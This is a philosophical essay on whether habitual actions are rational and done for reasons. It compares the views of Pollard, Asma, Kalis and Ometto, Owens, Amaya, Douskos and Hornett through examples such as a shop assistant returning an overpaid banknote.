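If habitual actions are not done for reasons, the reasons theory implies that they are not rational. Pollard thinks this refutes the theory, because most of what people do is habitual, so rational agents would act non-rationally most of the time. He requires any theory of rational action to avoid this result. *The Rationality of Habitual Actions*, another of his papers, begins from the same observations, that we spend far more time acting habitually than acting on conscious thought and that we are nevertheless rational creatures.

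One might object that a person can be a swimmer although she spends most of the day on dry land, so perhaps a rational agent can spend most of the day acting without reason. Pollard could answer that an agent acts nearly all the time, so she is like someone who is almost always in the water, and nobody would call that person a swimmer if she usually sank. But sinking corresponds to acting irrationally. If most of Ruth's actions were neither rational nor irrational, she could still be rational in the actions where it mattered. Philosophers have usually recognised such an intermediate class, and as long as it exists, Pollard's condition is not compelling.

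Pollard proposes to abolish the intermediate class. He thinks that philosophers have found little use for it except as a place to put awkward cases. He also thinks that the reasons theory rests on an unproved assumption that all rational actions share a single feature that makes them rational. Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that we call many things games although no single feature makes them all games, and rational actions may be similar. It would not help to define an action as rational if it is either done for reasons or habitual. That would be like defining a bank as either a financial institution or the edge of a river, and an opponent could reply that "rational" has two meanings.

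Following a suggestion by Bernard Gert, Pollard defines a rational action as one that is not irrational. He illustrates this with a contrast that the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen took from the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes. Prussian law forbade everything it did not permit, whereas English law permits everything it does not forbid. The reasons theory resembles Prussian law because it demands a justification for every action. Pollard's own theory, which he calls the permissive conception, resembles English law.

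The theory therefore needs an account of irrational action. Pollard describes several ways in which habitual action can go wrong:

- A person may fail to notice something that tells against the action, as when someone goes on typing after the screen has frozen.
- She may act automatically when the situation is unusual or dangerous and she has time to think.
- The habit itself may be irrational, like leaving dirty dishes for days.

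Pollard adds that people can also deliberate too much, for instance by wondering whether to call an ambulance for someone whose life is in danger. Killian, who walks to work by his usual route on an ordinary morning, makes none of these mistakes, so his walk is rational. If the route were flooded and he set off anyway, his walk would be irrational, although his habit would still be sensible.

This standard is higher than it looks, because Pollard explains irrationality mainly by reference to reasons. Someone who is inattentive misses a reason not to act, so Killian's walk is rational only if he has not overlooked any good reason to do something else. An assistant who kept handing out change after being told that the till contained forged notes would not meet the standard.

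But many pointless actions pass this test. Idly twiddling one's fingers is rational on this view, and so is Kant's lawyer's habit of touching a piece of string, provided that he could stop if he had reason to. Ruth and Colin pass too. The permissive conception is a reply to people who think that habitual action is *contrary* to reason. Defenders of the mechanism view claim instead that reason has no part in habitual action, and they could agree that a blind routine is often harmless.

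Pollard accepts that the permissive conception explains too little about why we *should* act as we do. He supplements it by arguing that an action is reasonable if there is something to be said for it, whether or not the agent has thought of it. He claims there are always two things to be said for a habitual action: the person has done it before without failing, and doing it automatically takes less effort than the alternatives. The lecturer who marks too harshly is a counterexample to the claim about past failure.

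The larger difficulty is that things that are not rational agents can also behave reasonably. Pollard's own examples include a dog that buries a bone to keep it from scavengers and a plant that bends towards the light. Unlike the plant's behaviour or the finger-twiddler's, Ruth's action is both reasonable and not irrational. But so is Colin's, because the customer ought to have his money whatever Colin's motive is. Ruth returns the note *because* it is the customer's. That is why we want to call her habit rational, and neither of Pollard's standards includes this connection.

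### Is the reason only standing guard?

Pollard's account brings in reasons through intervention control, but this may not show that the habitual action itself is rational. He points out that people can have this control over things other than their own bodies, as a child-minder reading in another room with a baby alarm beside him has it over the children. Suppose the shop installs a machine that counts the customer's notes and pushes out any surplus, and Ruth watches it, ready to switch it off. She has intervention control over what the machine does, and we would blame her if she ignored a fault, but we would not say that the machine acts rationally when it pushes out a note.

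If Ruth watched over her habit as she might watch over a machine, only the watching would be rational. A defender of the mechanism view could then accept everything Pollard says about control and describe habit as a blind process supervised by an alert person. Pollard can reply that a habitual action involves the agent's own body, and that she is partly responsible for the habit because she either cultivated it or did nothing to lose it. But Ruth could also have built the machine and could wear it on her wrist, so neither point distinguishes a habit from a machine she supervises.

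A better answer starts from the small adjustments that Pollard calls minor interventions. Ruth hunts for a two-pound coin, speaks up for a customer who is hard of hearing, or runs to the door with a forgotten purse. She does these things without interrupting the habit and for the same end as the habit, that people should have what is theirs. It would be artificial to call the habit blind and attribute each adjustment to something else. Pollard does not develop the point, and suggests that the body may make some of these adjustments on its own.

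The watching also shows less about Ruth's reasons than it seems to. Colin is just as ready as she is to stop when something is wrong, but what counts as wrong for him depends on the camera. Intervention control makes both of them responsible for what they do, but to learn why either of them is being honest, we would have to know which facts would make them stop.

### Reasons the agent need not see

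*Can Virtuous Actions be Both Habitual and Rational?* (2003) presents the same conflict between habit and the reasons theory, but this time Pollard keeps the theory. He argues that it can accommodate habitual actions if reasons are even more independent of the agent's mind than Dancy thinks. Dancy holds that reasons are facts, but that the agent has to be aware of them. If we drop that requirement, the fact that the money belongs to the customer can be Ruth's reason for returning it even if she is thinking only about the weather.

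Pollard had considered this move at the end of his discussion in the thesis and decided against it. He gave three grounds:

1. Such reasons would be so unlike what other philosophers mean by the word that even those who think reasons are facts would not recognise them.
2. We would lose the account of what a person does when she steps in, since stepping in means acting on a reason she can see.
3. Nothing guarantees that all rational actions have reasons even in this wide sense.

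The second objection is serious, though he might have answered it by saying that people see their reasons when they intervene and don't need to see them the rest of the time.

The 2003 view has the advantage of giving Ruth a reason *for* returning the note, whereas on the permissive conception there was merely no reason against it. But it makes reasons too easy to have. The man's chance meeting with an old friend would become his reason for going for a walk, although he did not know that it would happen. If awareness no longer matters, something else has to distinguish Ruth from him, and also from Colin, since the fact that the money belongs to the customer favours returning it in both Ruth's case and Colin's. The natural suggestion is that Ruth's habit depends on that fact and Colin's does not. But this is a claim about how the fact guides her, and it does not follow from the view that her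 reason is a fact outside her mind.

In *Explaining Actions With Habits* (2006), Pollard turns to how we explain actions by habits, and treats this as a form of explanation in its own right. Such an explanation relates the action to a pattern of behaviour that the person regularly performs in characteristic circumstances and that repetition has made automatic. For example, we say that someone put the kettle on through force of habit, or that she missed her turning because she drove straight on out of habit. On this view, we need not translate such remarks into statements about what she wanted and believed.

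Another paper from that year concerns how a habit relates to the actions it explains. In the thesis, Pollard had suggested that the habit, together with the familiar circumstances, causes the action. He now argued that a habit cannot cause a present action, because it is spread out over the person's history. He held instead that the action partly constitutes the habit. Ruth's returning the note today is one of the acts that make up her habit, just as a single match is part of a football season and not an effect of it. He also came to treat a person's habits as part of what makes her the agent she is, which explains why an action can be fully her own even though she gave it no thought.

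This accounts well for ownership, but it cannot show that an action is rational, because people's bad habits are as much their own as their good ones. The driver who misses her turning acts from her own habit and still ends up in the wrong place. An explanation by habit also leaves out the difference between Ruth and Colin. Both return notes regularly, automatically and in the same circumstances, so the same habit would explain what they both do.

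### Habit and skill

Christos Douskos argued in 2017 that Pollard's account has a more basic fault, because it applies alike to habits and skills, which Douskos's later work distinguishes. He also thinks that Pollard neglects the different ways we use the idea of habit to explain and assess what people do, because Pollard shares certain assumptions with the philosophers he criticises.

Pollard's thesis contains plenty of material that Douskos could use. To show that too much deliberation can be irrational, Pollard describes a sculler, a rower with a pair of oars, who thinks about each movement of his arms and back during a race and so loses his rhythm. The example is convincing, but it concerns *how* to row. By Pollard's definition an action is automatic if the agent does not deliberate about *whether* to do it, and the sculler settled that before the race began. The example shows that attention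 to detail can spoil a skilled performance, but not that someone who habitually rows on Wednesdays would be irrational to wonder, one wet Wednesday, whether to go.

We also assess skills and habits differently. We judge the sculler's technique by how well it works, but we judge a habit by whether it is a good one to have. A habit also inclines a person to act, whereas the sculler's technique gives him no inclination to row. Ruth needs skill to tell by touch that two notes are stuck together, and Colin may be better at it. Like Aristotle's doctor, she could misuse her skill and still have it, but she would no longer be honest.

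## Can someone act for a reason without thinking of it?

Pollard's accounts leave out what connects Ruth's act with the fact that the money is the customer's. Other philosophers have tried to supply the connection while allowing that she is thinking about the weather. Lieke Asma, in *Habitual virtuous action and acting for reasons* (2022), considers three proposals:

- Radical externalism, Pollard's view in 2003: a reason is a fact, and it need have no place in the agent's mind.
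- Unconscious psychologism: a reason is a mental state, such as a desire or a belief, that can move the agent without her being aware of it.
- Unconscious factualism: a reason is a fact that the agent registers without being aware of it.

Asma argues that none of these views gives reasons their proper role. A person's reason has to be something she acts on and has to show what she saw in acting as she did. Radical externalism fails this test because it gives Colin the same reason as Ruth.

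### Goals and facts outside awareness

The American philosopher Nancy Snow defended a version of unconscious psychologism in 2006. She drew on psychological research suggesting that a situation can trigger a goal without the person noticing. In experiments that John Bargh and colleagues published in 2001, people who had come across words such as "strive" in a puzzle then did better at a second task. Snow thinks virtue can work in a similar way. Ruth has long wanted people to have what is theirs, so an overpayment activates her mental representation of that goal, and she returns the note. For Snow, her act is rational because it serves a goal of hers, even though she is not aware of her reason at the time.

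The research has not held up well. In 2013 Christine Harris, Harold Pashler and two colleagues reported two failed attempts to reproduce Bargh's result. In 2016 Evan Weingarten and colleagues pooled 133 studies of such word cues and found a small average effect, which was stronger for goals people valued. They saw little sign that unpublished failures had inflated it, but statistical checks for this are not very reliable.

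Snow could defend her account without these experiments. They tested whether a stray word can give someone a goal for a few minutes, whereas her account requires only that a goal Ruth has had for years can guide her in situations where she has often pursued it. For the same reason, the experiments give Snow little support. Psychologists also disagree about whether current goals drive habits at all. Kalis and Ometto report that some describe habit as the automatic pursuit of a goal, while others think it is directed at a goal only derivatively, because the person had that goal when forming the habit.

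Kalis and Ometto argue that even if Ruth does have the unconscious desire and belief, this is not enough for her to act on them as reasons. They use Davidson's example of a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope, and knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hold loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go for that reason. Similarly, Ruth's desire for the customer to have his money might be so strong that her hand shakes and she drops the note in front of him.

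Defenders of the causal theory often respond to such cases by adding a requirement, for example that the agent must have a plan for reaching her end or must endorse her desire as a reason. But Peter Railton, who extends the theory to habit, allows that people acting from habit neither choose nor endorse their reasons as reasons. Kalis and Ometto therefore see a tension between the two parts of the theory, because Railton says Ruth does not need the awareness that would distinguish her from the nervous assistant.

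They do not claim that the problem has no solution, and a causal theorist has a promising reply. If the note fell on the floor, Ruth would pick it up and hand it over, which she would not do out of mere nervousness. An unconscious process could guide her in this way. Railton also allows the agent some awareness. As Bermúdez and Felletti explain, he thinks that automatic evaluations produce feelings, as when someone about to tell a story senses that the topic is making people uncomfortable and stops. Ruth might feel that something was wrong before she knew what it was.

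Unconscious factualism faces a different problem. Ruth and Colin both register by touch that they are holding two notes, but she treats the overpayment as a ground for giving the customer his money, while he treats it as a risk to his job. Registering a fact is therefore not the same as taking it to favour something. If we add that Ruth does take it that way, we still have to explain how she can do so without being aware of it.

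### Anscombe's question

Asma, like Kalis and Ometto, turns instead to Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). Anscombe holds that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. The question does not apply if the agent didn't know what she was doing. Someone who leans against a doorbell without noticing can only answer that she didn't know she was ringing it. The question also doesn't apply if she works out that she must be ringing it because nobody else is near the door, since she then knows it only as a bystander would. Ruth, however, knows that she is giving the customer a note without having to watch her hand, which Anscombe calls knowledge without observation.

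The agent's knowledge is also practical knowledge, because she knows how one thing she is doing serves another. In Kalis and Ometto's example, a cook takes an onion in order to chop it, chops it to make risotto, and makes risotto for a Christmas dinner. If someone kept asking her "Why?", she would give each of these purposes in turn, and if someone asked "How are you making the dinner?", she could give the steps in reverse order. On this view, practical reasoning consists in knowing this order of means and ends. The cook need not go through it beforehand to know why she is reaching for another onion.

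This is an unusual way to think about practical reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* describes almost all mainstream work since the early 1970s as psychologistic, meaning that it explains practical reasoning by how mental states such as desires work. The entry presents Candace Vogler, who follows Anscombe, as trying to do for practical reasoning what Gottlob Frege did for logic. Frege insisted that whether a conclusion follows from its premises does not depend on what happens in anyone's mind.

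Kalis and Ometto think that habitual action seems to lack reasons only because philosophers assume that deliberation must come before the action it explains, and that someone who is aware of her reasons must be thinking about them. But people know many things they are not thinking about. Ruth knows her address while she counts change, and she can know in the same way why she is peeling two banknotes apart.

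The Anscombean view distinguishes Ruth from Colin, which neither of Pollard's standards did. Ruth is separating the notes to give the customer the extra one, so that he has his money. Colin is separating them so that the till balances and he keeps his job. Their hands make the same movements, but as parts of different actions.

Asma also uses practical knowledge against Pollard, in a case that Bermúdez and Felletti describe. A woman regularly goes to physiotherapy, where the therapist moves her arm up and down. She could stop the movement at any time, and it is part of her physiotherapy habit, so Asma thinks Pollard would have to count it as her action. But the therapist is moving the arm. The patient knows without observation that she is attending her appointment, but she lacks that kind of knowledge of the arm's movement.

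### Does reason only interrupt?

Many psychologists and philosophers think that people act from habit by default and deliberate when something goes wrong. This "default-interventionist" picture comes from theories that divide thinking into automatic processes and slower ones that use working memory. Combined with the causal theory, it suggests that people act for reasons only when the slower processes produce the action. On this view, Ruth acted for a reason on the day she stopped to query a forged note, but not on the hundreds of days when she gave people their money.

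Kalis and Ometto accept that people often act without deliberating first. They think people can still act for reasons in these cases, because an agent's practical knowledge guides her movements for as long as she is acting. If they are right, Ruth uses her reason on ordinary days too, and we need not compare her to someone watching a machine.

Agnes Moors criticises the default-interventionist picture on psychological grounds. In an abstract for the University of Antwerp's *Conference: Habit in Action* (2026), she proposes that stimulus-driven and goal-directed processes run at the same time and compete, and that the goal-directed ones often win. If she is right, goals are at work even when the agent does not intervene. But her goal-directed process detects a discrepancy and selects an action by its expected utility, so it is the sort of inner cause that Railton needs and is less helpful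 to Anscombe's followers.

Slips are harder for the Anscombean view to explain. Bermúdez and Felletti ask whether it can allow for habitual actions that are intentional but irrational. A driver who means to visit a friend but follows his usual route home seems not to know what he is doing, yet he is driving home intentionally, since his habit guides him there.

Kalis and Ometto answer a similar worry about the runner who reaches for her shoes although she has injured her knee. She has a reason, because she could say that she was going for a run if someone asked her why. That reason conflicts with her earlier decision to rest, which she has forgotten or abandoned. They are less sure about the Soviet soldiers who marched in formation, and say that it depends on whether the soldiers could have said why they were doing it. Michiel Esseling, in another abstract for the University of Antwerp conference,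 describes some slips as "practical amnesia", in which the agent loses sight of the wider context of her action. If Ruth pushes a note back at a customer who has just told her it is for the charity, she knows what she is doing and what for, but has lost track of what he said.

This seems the right way to treat Ruth and the runner. The driver's case is less clear, because if a passenger asked why he was going this way, he might be as surprised as the person leaning on the doorbell. But he did know that he was driving straight on, so he may be surprised only about where he was supposed to be going.

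### "It wasn't mine"

Suppose a researcher asks Ruth at the end of her shift why she returned a note that morning, and she says, "It wasn't mine." She is giving the fact that made returning the note the right thing to do, whereas the cook's answers mentioned a further goal. Kalis and Ometto concentrate on means and ends, but they note that Anscombe also accepts answers that look back, such as "because he killed my brother".

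Pollard would worry that this is a rationalisation, which Ruth has supplied only because somebody asked.

People sometimes give mistaken explanations of their own actions. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), people chose the best of several identical pairs of stockings and then explained their choice by differences in quality that did not exist. Mazar and Wood (2022), in *Illusory feelings, elusive habits*, found a similar error in an online experiment on helping with 809 adults and a study of everyday coffee drinking by 112 American students. Habit strength predicted what participants did at least as well as inner states such as mood, but participants mostly explained their behaviour by inner states, even when they had an incentive to be accurate. They made the same mistake about other people, which suggests that they were applying a general theory of why people act rather than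 misreading their own inner states.

If this were true of most good conduct, it would affect more than the theory of habit. Badhwar, in *Reasoning about Wrong Reasons, No Reasons, and Reasons of Virtue*, points out that almost every ethical theory requires people to do the right thing for the right reasons. If most people unwittingly act for the wrong reasons or for none, all these theories need revising.

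Kalis and Ometto reply that the people choosing stockings were wrong about why one pair seemed best, but not about what they were doing. They were picking the pair they thought best, and said so. Similarly, a student who says she is drinking coffee because she feels low may be wrong about what made her want it, but she knows she filled the kettle to make coffee.

This does not protect enough of Ruth's answer. Nobody doubts that she knew she was giving the customer a note, but she may have done it so that people would think well of her rather than so that he would have his money. Kalis and Ometto deny that anyone can be mistaken about the order of her own means and ends, since what she is doing intentionally depends on what she takes herself to be doing. But Colin might sincerely believe that he returned a note because it wasn't his, although he would have kept it if the camera had been off.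 Kalis and Ometto allow for a good deal of self-deception, and it is hard to see why that could never include a mistake like Colin's.

A better reply to Pollard uses another of their suggestions, that people who state their intentions are committing themselves to something, not reporting an inner event. If Ruth were reporting a thought, her answer would be false unless she had had the thought. But "It wasn't mine" can be true even if she was thinking only about the weather, as long as the customer's ownership of the note governed what she did. If it did, she could have given the same answer with the note still in her hand, without stopping to work it out. Her answer would also fit what she does on other occasions, such as keeping a note that is a gift. An explanation invented afterwards might fit this one act just as well, but there would be no reason to expect it to fit the others, and Colin's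 answer would fail at the charity stall.

On this reply, Ruth's sincere word is no longer final, because her answer has to agree with the rest of her conduct. That departs from Kalis and Ometto, but it matches how we treat one another, since we stop believing people who give good reasons and never act on them. The reply does not refute the causal theory, because Railton could accept the same evidence and say that an unconscious concern for the customer explains the whole pattern. The evidence can show that Ruth had this reason without settling what it is to have a reason.

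Murphy‐Hollies (2024), in *The Know‐How of Virtue*, argues that people who misunderstand why they acted can still develop virtue. This includes people who confabulate, giving reasons after the event that do not capture what moved them. If Colin tells the old man, "Of course I ran after you, it was your wallet," he has given himself a standard to live up to, even if that was not why he ran.

### Where the questions stop

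Asma has since raised a difficulty for Kalis and Ometto. If it does not matter whether deliberation comes before an action, nothing seems to distinguish habitual actions from others. In her own abstract for the Antwerp conference, she suggests that the difference lies in where the "Why?" questions stop. Anscombe thought that they must end in an answer that shows what is good or pleasant about the action, such as "It's healthy". Asma proposes that habit makes them end sooner. Someone may at first shower every night because it is pleasant. Once this is a habit, she wants the shower for itself and may leave a party early to have it, but she no longer knows, or needs to know, any further reason. This would also explain why the runner puts on her shoes despite her knee, since the good that running once did her is no longer part of how she understands the action.

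Asma's proposal fits the shower example better than it fits Ruth's. If handing back notes had become desirable in itself for Ruth, she would have no reason to treat a note given as a gift differently from one given by mistake. Colin could also come to find it desirable in itself once he had stopped thinking of the camera, and then nothing would distinguish him from Ruth. Asma could answer that Ruth has come to want, for its own sake, to give people what belongs to them. That would bring Asma close to Aristotle, who requires a just person to choose just acts for their own sake, but Ruth would still have to take account of whose money it is when she acts from habit.

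## If a habit does not supply a reason, what does it contribute to an action?

The woman in Asma's example leaves a party early because she wants her shower. Owens thinks habit can even lead people to do things in which they see no good at all, and that such acts can still make sense.

Owens's opponents, whom he calls rationalists, hold that an intentional action makes sense only if the agent sees something good in it. Owens tests this idea with the example of a man who eats sawdust because he craves it. The man does not expect to enjoy it, to feel better afterwards, or even to be rid of his craving. The craving explains why he eats the sawdust, but his action still makes no sense to us, and Joseph Raz would doubt that it is intentional. Owens allows that a craving may not be enough to make sense of an action, but argues that a habit can be.

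### Acting from habit with nothing to be said for it

Chris walks to a beach that his friends recommended, wearing swimming trunks as always, and finds almost everyone there naked. He has to decide whether to undress, thinks "I don't go naked in public", and keeps his trunks on. Like Sarah, who tells the author what she thought of his chapter, he makes a choice without weighing its merits.

A rationalist can try to find some good that Chris sees in staying dressed. Chris might want to avoid embarrassment, but he may be proud of his body and expect none. He might think that following a habit saves time and trouble, but Owens replies that someone who reasons like this is not acting from habit, because a habit bypasses such reasoning.

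The rationalist might appeal instead to a good that Chris does not have in mind. For example, breaking the habit here might make Chris more likely to undress on some occasion when he shouldn't. Owens answers that even if sawdust cured the man of a vitamin deficiency, it would still make no sense for him to eat it. Eating it would make sense, however, if he wrongly believed that it was good for him. So whether an action makes sense does not seem to depend on benefits the agent knows nothing about.

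Policies, like habits, let people act without going over their reasons, but Owens thinks a policy depends on its original reasons in a way that a habit does not. Suppose a man runs every lunchtime because he thinks it will add five years to his life, and then learns that running is more likely to give him a seizure. If he carries on merely because it is his policy, he is like someone obeying a hypnotist. A habit may never have had a single set of reasons. Another man goes for a walk on Monday because the sun is shining, on Tuesday to take his mind off work and on Wednesday to escape a family row. By Friday he has the habit of a daily walk. Owens thinks it can make sense for him to go even on a day when he sees nothing to be said for it.

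Such a walk differs from eating sawdust because the agent's view of the habit still controls whether he acts on it. Sarah does not have to think about the value of truthfulness before she answers the author. But if she came to believe that truthfulness was no virtue, her habit would no longer make sense of her answer. She also has to value truthfulness for its own sake, because knowing that it usually has good effects would not make sense of her answer if she could see that it would have none this time.

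This lets the rationalist reply that if Sarah values truthfulness for its own sake, she presumably sees something good in telling the author the truth, since that is an instance of it. Owens denies that the value of a habit passes to each act that comes from it. Chris's case supports him, because it is hard to say what good there is in wearing trunks on a nudist beach. But it is also hard to believe that Chris's habit is valuable for its own sake. Owens suggests that Chris may value the custom of dressing in public, and a rationalist can then say that Chris sees some good in respecting the custom here. Owens is right that people often choose from habit without looking for any good in the act, but he has not shown that they would find none if they looked.

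Owens's account also allows an honest person to have regrets. Sarah can be sorry that she cannot advance her career by flattering her boss, as long as she isn't tempted to do it. When Ruth's rent is due, she may wish that the extra twenty pounds were hers. Aristotle would count this against her, but Owens would not unless she began to consider keeping the money.

### When habit goes against belief

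Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) open a paper on habits and goals with the example of a professor who, while thinking about his research, heads for the door he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for renovation. Slips like this seem to support psychologists' usual view that cues trigger habits directly, and with it the mechanism view, because the professor's knowledge does not affect where he goes.

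Douskos (2018), in *Deliberation and Automaticity in Habitual Acts*, describes how psychologists measure the strength of a habit by how often it produces slips, or unintended responses. This is a reasonable way to compare two habits. But it gives the highest scores to habits that override people's intentions, so it does not show whether habits usually work against intentions or with them.

According to Amaya in *Out of Habit*, a slip is a mistake in carrying out an intention. Someone sets out to do a thing she knows how to do and, without changing her mind, does something else, acting against what she believes at the time. For example, she writes last year's date on a cheque in January, or drives to her old address after moving house.

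Amaya's main example is the killing of Oscar Grant, whom the police officer Johannes Mehserle shot on a station platform in Oakland, California, on 1 January 2009. Mehserle had warned Grant that he would use his taser. The prosecution argued that he shot Grant deliberately. The defence argued that he meant to draw the taser on his left side but drew the gun on his right, and Amaya accepts the central part of this account. A court convicted him of manslaughter and sentenced him to two years in prison. Amaya stresses that calling the shooting a slip does not excuse it, and he doubts that even using the taser would have been lawful.

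Amaya argues that the habit did not simply interfere with what Mehserle was trying to do, since much of his behaviour fitted his intention to use a taser. He moved back, as an officer should before firing a taser, and pulled the trigger once, whereas police officers learn to fire a gun two or three times in succession. He followed a routine he had practised for subduing people, rather than reaching for his wallet or car keys.

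Amaya contrasts this with the Stroop task, in which people have to name the colour of a printed word that spells the name of a different colour. Reading the word slows them down or causes mistakes even when they know it has this effect, whereas someone who notices that she is about to slip can usually stop herself.

Amaya rejects the explanation that Mehserle briefly believed his taser was on his right, because beliefs combine with other beliefs and affect many kinds of action. If Mehserle had believed this, he would have reached to his left if he had wanted his gun, and nothing suggests that he was confused in this way. People who slip also tend to perform the action they have rehearsed more. Mehserle had practised for many hours with a gun, but his taser training lasted ten hours, and he was not allowed to carry a gun during it. His instructors had warned him that officers could confuse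 the two weapons. Someone with a false belief would have learned something from this warning, but Mehserle already knew the information in it.

Amaya concludes that a habit can guide an intentional action in place of a belief. He compares habits with default reasoning. If we hear that Tweety is a bird, we conclude that she can fly, unless we learn that she is a penguin. Similarly, a person's habit takes her straight from an intention to the usual way of carrying it out, unless something to the contrary comes to mind. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder object that habits have no content, so they cannot show why an action was rational. Amaya replies that a habit and the agent's intention can together show this.

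He also thinks that people who act from such habits act for a reason, though it may be a bad one. On his view, a person acts for a reason if the action comes from a disposition that generally tracks reasons and that the person acquired partly because it tracked them.

A defender of the mechanism view could accept much of this. Psychologists count people's aims among the circumstances that can trigger a habit, so the intention to subdue someone might set off the drawing of a gun much as a bell sets off a dog's salivation. Amaya has to rely on how the person acquired the habit, and he excludes habits that result from classical conditioning or drugs. But a dog can also acquire a habit of sitting because sitting has often got it a biscuit, so a history of success is not enough to show that someone acts for a reason.

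Another objection is that we shouldn't base a theory of rational action on mistakes. But the professor's habit had taken him to his office correctly for years before the door closed, and it would be odd to say it began to guide him only on the day it failed.

Amaya's account distinguishes Ruth from Colin better than Pollard's does. If a habit serves the kind of intention it grew out of, Ruth's habit serves her intention to give customers their money, and Colin's serves his intention to keep his job. At the charity stall, Colin's habit would have no such intention to serve.

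### Deliberating and still acting from habit

Amaya and the psychologists he disagrees with both describe people who act without stopping to think. Owens allows that someone may choose from habit, but not by weighing the merits. Douskos rejects this restriction. He calls the idea that habit excludes deliberation the Received View, and argues that it overlooks some of the ways a habit can explain an act.

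In one of Douskos's examples, John has played tennis every Sunday for years. This Sunday a friend invites him to a birthday party, and he chooses tennis after weighing the two. Matt, who has no such habit, also plays this Sunday, after considering several options. On the Received View, both men simply act on a decision. But John never thought of going to the museum, which would have been the best choice. Douskos holds that John's habit limited the options he considered and so helps to explain what he did. He cites experiments on travel choices which suggest that habit narrows people's attention in this way.

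A habit can also give people something to weigh when they deliberate. Helen always stays at the same London hotel. Her friends persuade her that others are better value, but after thinking it over she books the usual one because she feels at home there. Sophie also books the hotel where she always stays, but only because a conference organiser happens to recommend it. Douskos says that Helen acts from habit and Sophie does not, although both deliberate.

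Hornett (2023), in *The Force of Habit*, agrees with Douskos's conclusion but not with all of his arguments. He thinks that limiting someone's options is not enough to explain what they do. A man who loves his wife would never consider humiliating her, but when he is a little rude to her, he does not do it out of love. An opponent could also say that Helen's attachment to the hotel fully explains what she does, whether or not a habit produced that attachment.

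Hornett offers two further cases. Bert is choosing between a café with good food that is dull and one that is lively but cold. He cannot decide, so he goes to the diner where he always eats. Clyde, an unpleasant boss, has a habit of firing someone whenever he is angry. One day he loses his temper and, after a moment's thought, fires Alex, whom he dislikes most. Clyde's habit explains why he fired Alex rather than leaving him alone, while his deliberation explains why he fired Alex rather than somebody else. Hornett concludes that Clyde did one thing from both habit and deliberation.

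A critic might say that Clyde's habit is only to *decide* to fire people. Hornett answers that this would be a different habit, because someone could have it without ever firing anyone, whereas Clyde must have actually fired people to have his.

Owens could accept most of these cases. Clyde deliberated about whom to fire but not about whether firing someone was a good idea. Bert weighed the merits of the cafés but did not choose the diner on its merits. Helen's case is harder for Owens to accept, because she did choose the hotel on its merits, and one of them was that she felt at home there.

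Douskos has also written about habit and intention. If an act is intentional only when the right mental states cause it, then an automatic response to the circumstances seems not to be intentional. He thinks the problem disappears if reasons are facts, since the circumstances that prompt the act can then also be the agent's reason for it. For example, a phone's ringing both makes someone reach for it and is her reason for doing so. This resembles Pollard's 2003 view and faces the same difficulty, because the overpayment prompts both Ruth and Colin.

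Douskos's distinction between habit and skill matters here too. Ruth needs skill to separate two notes, and she would separate them just as skilfully if she stopped to consider whether to return one.

### Is familiarity a reason?

If a person can deliberate and still act from habit, the force of habit cannot be automaticity. Hornett argues in his doctoral thesis, *Familiar Paths* (2021), that habits affect the reasons for which people act, because they are tendencies to do things for the reason that doing them is familiar. Only people with a similar history share this reason. Hornett therefore rejects the assumption that habits do not supply reasons. Kalis and Ometto's Anscombean account also allows people to act for reasons when they act from habit, but those reasons are ordinary ones, such as making dinner.

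In his 2023 paper, Hornett explains why familiarity should count in favour of an option. Bert knows what the diner is like, and the other cafés might disappoint him. They might also be much better, which would outweigh his reason to go to the diner, but Hornett says that "an outweighed reason is still a reason". He adds that even if Bert expects the diner and a café to be equally good, he can be more confident about the diner.

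Hornett holds that the force of habit is the feeling that something is the familiar thing to do. Like pain or fear, this feeling can move people before they deliberate, which explains why they usually act from habit without thinking. They can also stand back from the feeling, as Helen does.

Hornett uses the same feeling to explain slips. William James remarked that people take out their own latchkey at a friend's front door. According to Hornett, taking out the key feels like the familiar thing to do there, although it isn't. This is compatible with Amaya's claim that people who slip have no false belief, because an action can feel familiar to someone who doesn't believe that it is, just as a stick in water looks bent even to someone who knows that it is straight.

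Hornett argues that a feeling of familiarity need not weaken as a habit gets stronger, even if repetition dulls experience. The feeling is not a sensation like a tickle, on this view, and a room's fading into the background is part of its becoming familiar. Nor does Hornett think that the staleness of familiar things must put people off, since unpleasant feelings often keep people doing what causes them, as when sadness makes someone dwell on her troubles.

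These replies are plausible, but the reason itself is weak. If Bert tried one of the cafés, he would find out whether it was better, which counts against always choosing what he knows. Pollard's lecturer, who has always marked essays too harshly, knows exactly what result to expect, but that is hardly a reason to mark harshly again.

Familiarity also seems to be the wrong kind of reason for Ruth. If she returned the note because returning notes was familiar to her, she would be no more honest than Colin, who finds it just as familiar. Hornett's treatment of Clyde suggests a better answer. Ruth gave the note back rather than keeping it because it was the customer's. She may have given it back across the counter immediately, rather than calling the manager, because this is how she always does it. On this view, her habit explains how she returned the note, but not the part of her action that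 makes her honest.

### Ruth on a bad morning

Suppose that one morning, with her rent overdue, Ruth does consider keeping the note but decides to give it back. On Owens's view, she has not acted from habit this time. Douskos can say she has, if years of returning notes gave weight to the considerations that decided the matter. Hornett would say she has if the pull of doing what she always does settled it. Amaya's account is mainly about how people carry out their intentions, so it allows that she might deliberate about whether to return the note and then hand it back in her usual way.

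Owens and Amaya disagree in a different way about Colin. Owens accepts that people can acquire a virtue such as truthfulness by telling the truth for all sorts of reasons, including fear of punishment. So he can call Colin honest, however Colin began, provided that Colin now returns notes from habit and would stop if he came to think that honesty was not a virtue. For Amaya, what Colin was trying to do when he formed the habit still matters.

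The four also disagree about bad habits. Imagine that during a Christmas collection the manager encouraged Ruth to drop customers' odd pennies into the charity tin. She still does it without asking them, although she now thinks it is wrong because the pennies are not hers to give.

Owens says that someone who regards smoking as a bad habit can still smoke intentionally if he thinks there is something to be said for smoking. Ruth likewise condemns her habit, so the habit cannot make sense of what she does, but the good the pennies do might. If she saw no good in dropping them in the tin either, she would be like the man eating sawdust. Hornett would say that she still has a reason, since the act is familiar, but that the customers' claim to their money outweighs it.

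Douskos would be interested in what the habit keeps her from considering. It may never occur to her to ask the customers, just as John never thought of the museum. He might also see the habit as a sign of her values, for instance that she doesn't take small sums seriously.

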